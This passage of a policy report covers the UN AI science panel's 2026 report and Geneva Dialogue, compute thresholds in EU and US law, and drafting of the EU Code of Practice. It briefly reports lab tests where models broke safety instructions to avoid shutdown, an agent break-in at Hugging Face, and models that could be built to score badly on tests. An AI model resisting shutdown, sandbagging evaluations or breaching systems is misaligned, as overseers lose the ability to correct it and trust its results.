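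The members divided into seven working groups on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. They ranked the groups they wanted to join. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met every week. At a retreat in Madrid in April, they set up a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions, with at least one volunteer from each group.

In Madrid the members also discussed what would happen if one of them rejected a conclusion so strongly that the report stalled. They decided that each member would read and sign off on the finished text, and that anyone who disagreed could have this stated at the end. Nobody could veto the majority's view. No member registered a disagreement, although under the published disclaimer none of them has to endorse every point.

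Ressa said that agreement across national lines had been remarkably easy. The members argued about the balance between risks and opportunities, and had roughly a month to do so. She warned that consensus makes a text more moderate, and told governments to expect "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She may well be right, but no dissent was recorded, so readers cannot tell which stronger statements were dropped, or whether some more optimistic ones were dropped too.

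Bengio did not mention any outside review of the draft, but said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts later. The apparent lack of outside review is a weakness compared with the IPCC, which sends its drafts to outside experts and governments for comment, but the deadline probably made it unavoidable. The panel published the report on 1 July 2026 and called it preliminary.

### What the panel found about governance

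The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and company pledges (section 3.7). It finds them fragmented, concentrated at the company level and rarely assessed for whether they work. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The panel fears that governance will become symbolic if its effectiveness is not measured.

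Tests of the models themselves have similar problems. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many older tests are now too easy to show which of two very capable models is better.

The panel wants evaluators to examine a whole system as people use it, including its tools, surroundings and users. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and permission to run code. Tests of single agents also miss what can happen when many agents interact, such as the communication between the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in.

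Many AI rules require human oversight, but the panel found that nobody has turned this into a measurable requirement. An inspector can check that a company has put a person in charge of an AI agent, but would find it much harder to check whether that person could notice a mistake and stop the agent in time.

The panel favours combining binding law with voluntary measures, and wants regular discussions between frontier developers, governments and scientists. It considers the existing venues, such as the AI summits and standards bodies, too narrow and irregular, and calls a UN platform "one promising option".

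This comes close to a recommendation, although Bengio had told the Assembly that the panel would make none, since recommendations would quickly politicise it. Governments had asked the panel for different things. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China itself wanted practical ones. India warned the panel against prescribing policy. By praising a UN platform, the panel supported an institution the United States had opposed five months earlier.

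The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its findings that existing instruments are fragmented and insufficient, so the two reports' agreement on this point is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate reviews would be. The panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective governance instruments are, so legislators cannot learn from its report whether compulsory audits make models safer.

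### The evidence dilemma

The panel also took its best-known idea, the evidence dilemma, from the International AI Safety Report. The dilemma is that governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence, but may act wrongly if they act early.

The dilemma arises because researchers need months or years to run a study, write it up and publish it, and developers release new models in the meantime. Bengio told the Assembly that governments would have to accept this gap and would sometimes make mistakes, either guarding against a danger that never arrives or ignoring a real one because the evidence was thin. He suggested that they borrow from risk management and consider how much is at stake in each case.

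In the summer of 2026, both sides of the dilemma, acting too early and acting too late, appeared within weeks of each other. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed over a weakness that the company considered minor, may have been premature. In its report of 1 July, the panel wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face break-in provided evidence from outside the laboratory, but only after the company had been harmed.

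The dilemma does not in itself favour acting early. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures, for instance, concerns one of its two sides. Some measures make the choice easier because they produce evidence. If developers have to report incidents and monitor their models after release, a regulator learns something whether the danger is large or small, and little is lost if it is small. The panel lists both measures among the possible responses and considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It adds that monitoring works less well for open-weight models, which people can run where the developer cannot observe them.

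The officials who presented the report were less even-handed. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Guterres said that waiting was becoming more harmful and urged leaders to act without delay. Ressa said that the risks were too high if the world stayed on its present path. They may be right, but they were judging which mistake is worse, and the panel left that judgement to governments when it described the dilemma.

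### How independent is the panel?

Governments argued over the panel's independence while negotiating the resolution. Oweke recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side, the developing countries, wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

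Both positions are reasonable. A government that has helped to set the questions is more likely to use the answers, which is part of the IPCC's strength. But governments can also obstruct the process, and Oweke notes that approval of IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel ended up with more freedom than the IPCC, but this also means that no government has approved any part of its report, so any of them can ignore it without going back on an earlier agreement.

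There was much wider agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Oweke questions whether the panel can be shielded from such firms.

The four members from these firms know things about AI that outsiders do not, and they cannot outvote the other 36. The main worry is that the 40 members work in seven groups of about six, where one person can do a lot to soften a paragraph before the other members see it. The open drafts and weekly meetings give some protection against this.

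When the EU asked in June how the panel dealt with conflicts of interest, Ressa listed the panel's safeguards. Members disclose their interests continually rather than once, they serve in a personal capacity, and the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. Members who suspect undue influence raise it with the rest of the panel. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders cannot verify most of them.

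Governments also wanted the UN itself to provide logistics and leave the content to the experts. This was because, according to Oweke, UN agencies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for shrinking donations and sometimes give advice that serves their own interests.

The most basic problem is that the resolution did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text. Guterres then told the panel's members at their first meeting that they would establish their own working methods, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

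At the February vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. In June the UK was still asking whether the methodology would be published, and how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting. The members have used the sign-off procedure they devised in Madrid once, and everybody signed. It has not yet been tested by a serious disagreement, such as ten members rejecting a chapter.

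### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

In the six months before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups, which included companies, universities and civil society, put safety first.

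The panel's figures help explain the governments' choice. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A ministry in one of those countries can do little with a safety standard for frontier models if nobody on its staff can test those models.

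The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. In June the UK asked the panel to focus on access to scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone", which would both build capacity and improve safety. But many developing countries also want computing power, finance and technology transfer, which cost far more and do less for the safety of frontier models.

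Guterres opened the meeting with what he called three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the erosion of truth. He then went further than the panel could, asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them, according to the United Nations transcript, *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed a child safety pledge for companies and promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

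Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, saw polite agreement in Geneva that AI needs governing, but none on the purpose of governing it. He found the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, reluctant to make collective commitments. He also quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who was pleased that the panel's report included her organisation's concerns about AI and truth. But she said that "naming harms is not the same as governing them", and that some major frontier developers had stayed away.

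### What reached the co-chairs' summary

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes. They saw governments and other participants converging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

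- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
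- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Each of these has a counterpart in the panel's report. The first is the closest match, since the panel had also argued that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence the technology as well as access to it. The second follows the panel's findings on the concentration of computing power and talent, and the third follows its sections on human rights and children. The fourth resembles the panel's remark about a UN platform but omits the word "promising".

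The four areas leave out the findings most relevant to frontier AI, which concern the evidence dilemma, the weakness of safety tests, the behaviour of AI agents and developers' control over test results. Safety, the first choice of most groups outside government, has no area of its own. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas contain no such bans.

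The overlap probably does not show the panel's influence. The Group of 77 had called for capacity-building in August 2025, before the panel had any members. In June 2026, before the report was published, the president of the General Assembly had already said that no single country or company should write the rules alone. Governments may have found in the report what they already wanted, which would be closer to what Weiss calls symbolic use. A finding that governments had not been asking for would be better evidence of influence, but the four areas contain no obvious example.

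Some of the convergence is also weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements that participants made for the Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The paper argues that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the UN might obtain real commitments. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

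The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. They have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, a harder task than that of their predecessors, who could describe a discussion in their own words. The result will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027.

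The panel has begun to publish thematic briefs, and its first full annual report is due in time for the New York session. When governments negotiate the wording of an IPCC summary, scientists are present and can object to changes that misrepresent the evidence. The AI panel will present its findings in New York, but it is up to governments to agree on the common understandings, and they can omit any of the findings.

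## Computing-power thresholds: from research papers to legal text

Companies need to be able to tell whether a frontier AI law will cover their next model, preferably before they build it. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start by looking at training compute. By the end of that year, the United States had a compute threshold in force and EU negotiators had agreed on one. The two papers that make the fullest case for the idea came out in 2024, after these decisions.

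### Why researchers chose computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare data, algorithms and computing power, the three technical ingredients of an AI model. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can stop others from using them, and officials can count them. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that may use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Only a few companies can design and make the most advanced chips.

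These properties make hardware easy to govern, but for a threshold on models to work, training compute must also be related to what the finished model is like. Scaling laws provide the evidence for this relationship. They describe how a model's error rate, or loss, falls smoothly as developers add compute. Developers acted on this finding, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010.

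Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They still recommend using it, mainly for practical reasons. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Training at this scale is expensive, so most universities and start-ups stay below the threshold. A developer that used less compute just to avoid the rules would generally end up with a weaker model.

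Other measures reflect a model's danger more directly than computing power does, but they are harder to use at the start. Testers can examine a model's capabilities only after it exists, and they can't easily prove that it lacks a particular one. A developer could also design its model to score badly on these tests. Estimates of risk depend on assumptions about attackers and accidents, and there is hardly any past data to check them against. The number of users a model will have is unknown until it is released.

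Some researchers prefer effective compute, which adjusts a model's computing-power figure for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given score, the computing power of a model that uses it counts double. Heim and Koessler advise against putting effective compute in law for now, because researchers disagree about which score to use and regulators would need access to companies' secrets to check the adjusted figure.

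They conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer attention, and tests would then determine which safeguards it needs. They point out that the EU already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Counting the operations

Laws usually state training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

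C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

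6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶. Training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens would put it above both.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula and cite a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues in a footnote. Officials seldom show so clearly that they used a particular piece of research. The Commission also lets developers calculate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. By this method, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second would train the invented model in about 42 days.

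The developer would have to make its estimate before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. For the invented model, that gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, all of it above the EU threshold. A developer whose estimate came to 0.9 × 10²⁵ could be less sure whether its model would cross the threshold.

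Deciding which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data, including samples the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

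### What the thresholds trigger

The laws attach different duties to their thresholds. In the table, the reporting deadlines for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the information on Illinois audits comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Which models or developers | Main legal consequences |
|---|---|---|
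| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP; no revenue test | The law presumes high-impact capabilities and so systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data; no revenue test | The developer had to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests |
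| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
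| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

EU law presumes that a model above the computing-power threshold is among the most advanced. The developer can contest this, for instance by submitting test results, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make an advanced model harmless, whereas *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reads Article 51 as allowing a developer to make that argument. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

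### Where the numbers came from

The Commission has documented how it chose one threshold, 10²³ FLOP, above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose if the model generates language or turns text into images or video. A recital of the AI Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different number during its consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its example models, trained by academics and non-profits purely for research, were unrepresentative.

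The better-known thresholds have no such explanation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a smaller or larger number. The AI Act's recitals explain why compute is relevant to a model's capabilities, but that reasoning would support many other thresholds equally well. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council guided the political agreement of December 2023, but this does not explain the choice of 10²⁵.

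Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European threshold. Heim and Koessler note that no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold by July 2024. They conclude that the American order was aimed at future models, and the AI Act at both future models and the strongest existing ones. This is plausible and fits the milder American duties, which mostly involved reporting, but it is an inference from where the thresholds were set. Both are round powers of ten, which suggests that nobody calculated them from a measured level of danger.

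The American threshold is ten times the European one, but the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so it would take only about 20 months to grow tenfold. The gap was more noticeable in dollars. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run cost about $10 million at the European threshold and $104 million at the American one. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

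California's number probably came from the 2023 order. SB 53 repeats both the order's figure and its wording, "integer or floating-point operations", and Belfield already described 10²⁶ as an emerging standard in 2024. If so, the number remained in use after the order ended, and lawmakers had a reason to keep it that had little to do with risk, since companies already knew how to work with it.

### Smaller models and better methods

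Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, considers compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that better data and training methods increasingly let small models beat much larger ones. For example, the eight-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She also thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so no one can know where to set a threshold.

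Hooker's examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula above. Training one with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens takes about half as much. A small model that outperforms a larger one may therefore have used more compute. But her general point about efficiency is right, and Heim and Koessler accept it.

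Defenders of compute thresholds reply that Hooker overlooks their purpose. They are a first filter, meant to find the few models that might do something no earlier model could, and don't have to rank every model by danger. Those few have usually been the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

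The reply is convincing for new dangers but less so for known ones. Once the largest model can design a weapon, more efficient models will be able to do it a year or two later with less compute, and a threshold that rises with the frontier would miss these later models. Whether compute is a good filter therefore depends partly on whether a government wants early warning of new abilities or control over the spread of old ones.

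The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and the 2023 order required the US Commerce Secretary to update the American one regularly. But Heim and Koessler show that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given ability then takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, since more small companies can then afford to train models above the line. Cheaper chips are only a reason to raise it, because they make training more affordable without changing what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do. Heim and Koessler suspect that the AI Act's drafters misunderstood this when they listed "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for an update.

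*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ (both figures are medians). If the threshold stayed the same, regulators would have to supervise dozens of models that are nowhere near the frontier.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, although an old model can make good use of only so much extra computing time. The paper considers counting this computing toward the threshold, but whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how each customer used the model. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it can't know how long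 a customer will later run the model on each answer.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results, is less of a problem for the law than for the research behind it. The operations that adjust the model's parameters count towards the EU threshold, as in any other training. But Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore all computing power used after pre-training, based on figures from before developers began to sell models trained specifically to reason. If companies now use much more computing power in the later stages, counting only pre-training would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

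Distillation is a better way around a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as good. Suppose the invented 400-billion-parameter model is the teacher for a 70-billion-parameter student trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generated a trillion of the tokens, this would add only about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

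The student model would not necessarily escape the rules. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act allows other ways of identifying high-impact capabilities, including benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model itself, using criteria such as training data quality and number of users. Both routes require somebody to notice and test the model, and compute thresholds were attractive mainly because they avoided that work.

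Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by setting thresholds for developers instead of models. The revenue tests in California and New York do this in part. A company cannot reduce its revenue by distilling a model, and duties on the whole company can more easily cover a prototype used only internally, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid California's most extensive duties. Both states also kept the compute threshold, so a developer has to train a large model before its revenue matters.

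### Recommendations in 2025 and 2026

Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts every year to cover a set share of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presented similar ideas to policymakers. Cohere sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in where thresholds are set, but researchers without that interest have also moved towards a threshold that tracks the frontier.

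Heim helped write the main defence of thresholds in 2024 and then advised the Commission. The Commission's research service brought together 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. One of their studies, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. Erben, Negele and colleagues no longer think it practical to use compute to track a fixed level of capability. They admit that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

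Their advice on counting compute also differs from Heim and Koessler's. Erben and colleagues would include all compute that directly changes the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take much the same approach. Under both, developers should also notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, before it starts. The experts advised the Commission on the guidelines, so they may well have influenced both points. But the AI Act's recitals already mentioned fine-tuning and advance planning, so the Commission could have reached the same position without them.

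The Commission has been slower to act on the advice about the number itself. It kept 10²⁵ in the guidelines but called compute an imperfect proxy and left room to change its approach. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were about to cross the threshold, much as Clark had predicted.

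There is a reasonable case for waiting to change the threshold, because a company planning a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. A threshold tied to the largest existing model would be even less predictable. But the guidelines already say that the capability level that counts as "high-impact" will change over time, so a fixed number makes the presumption less accurate every year.

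The US government has tried measuring capability directly. An executive order of 2026 told federal agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking skills and to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to DLA Piper (2026). Such a test measures the danger more directly than any count of operations, and it could catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. However, developers can't run a classified test themselves to find out whether a model is covered, and no one can test a model before it is trained. This uncertainty is tolerable because the order's framework is voluntary. Cravath, an American law firm, argues that binding rules that apply only to certain models need clear criteria, and that a qualitative test with several parts would discourage innovation.

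## Outside experts drafting and enforcing EU rules

The AI Act places four extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, they must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models adequately secure. Like all developers of general-purpose models, they must also document their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

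The Act does not settle which tests are state of the art or how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice as operational guidance on such questions. These questions were probably left to a code partly because testing methods change faster than statutes. Politics probably played a part too, since negotiators who cannot agree on a detail may be glad to postpone it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl recount in *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

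The EU then gave researchers two formal roles. Outside experts wrote the code, and a panel of 60 scientists now helps enforce the Act by advising the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

In July 2024, the AI Office invited companies, academics, campaigners and others to take part in the drafting. It chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward, and set up four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The European Commission explained that participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

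Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), nine of the 13 experts, wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the only chapter on systemic risk. They included Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper recommending safety rules for frontier AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded the UK's AISI, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

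The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024, after a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions and a workshop with model developers. The second followed five weeks later, and by then around 1,000 stakeholders were taking part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments on systemic risk and dropped the earlier drafts' performance indicators. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline, with ten such commitments. The number of commitments is a poor guide to strictness, since drafters can merge two or move one into an appendix.

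### What a company promises

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework, its plan for managing systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with limits it set beforehand, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead. If necessary, it must hold back or withdraw the model.

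By the time of release, the company has to send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
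- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The code is much more precise than the Act, but each company still sets its own limits on acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The code is therefore much less strict than the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023.

### Which risks count

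In Commitment 2, companies promise to identify the systemic risks of their models. The drafters had to agree on a list of risks, although researchers had long disagreed about whether extreme risks or present harms deserved more attention.

In the second draft, the experts separated systemic risks, which companies had to look for, from additional risks that companies could consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list. In confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to become optional. The experts made it optional in the third draft. Companies would have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the optional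 risks.

The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly reversed this. Four risks are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Companies must also make a longer list of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. Discrimination is one of the examples they must consider. They can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model, but must tell the AI Office how they decided.

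Google and Microsoft clearly influenced the debate, and the identical wording suggests that they coordinated. But they also had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The drafters mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in a statement published with the chapter, and some of them had written about extreme risks long before the lobbying. The drafters might have moved discrimination off the compulsory list without the lobbying, though perhaps not between those two drafts.

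### Outside testers

Commitment 3 requires companies to analyse the risks they identify, partly by testing their models. Researchers had already supported outside testing in 2023, both in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and in Schuett's survey.

A representative of an AI governance non-profit, quoted anonymously by Corporate Europe Observatory, said that companies resisted the idea during the drafting, but that this was "nothing compared to" the resistance to the copyright rules. No individual company is known to have obtained a specific change.

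The final text requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. The company can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed or on the market, or if the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. A company that uses the second exception must justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

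The exception for similar models is sensible, since testers are scarce and should spend their time on new dangers. The other exception is more worrying because the company decides who is qualified. Few people can test a frontier model for biological risks, for example, so a strict rule could have delayed releases for reasons unrelated to safety. But a company that preferred not to find a tester could set demanding criteria, and the AI Office would have to work out whether the search was genuine.

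Companies also promise to give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to their models after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the requirement for external evaluation addresses long-standing concerns. The requirement goes further than the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no common method of testing.

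Anderljung and colleagues had wanted protection for whistleblowers, but the chapter mentions non-retaliation against staff only as one example of a healthy "risk culture". In their statement, the drafters called the existing legal protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office has since launched one, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

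### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list. Meta has not signed either (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

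Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies had some bargaining power during the drafting because they could refuse to sign, and a code that no leading developer signed would have been nearly useless. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

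### Too close to industry, or too far beyond the law?

Campaigners complained that the AI Office had given the companies privileged access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Some 350 other organisations had to use crowded online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves and submitted questions in advance for others to vote on. Civil society had a separate workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

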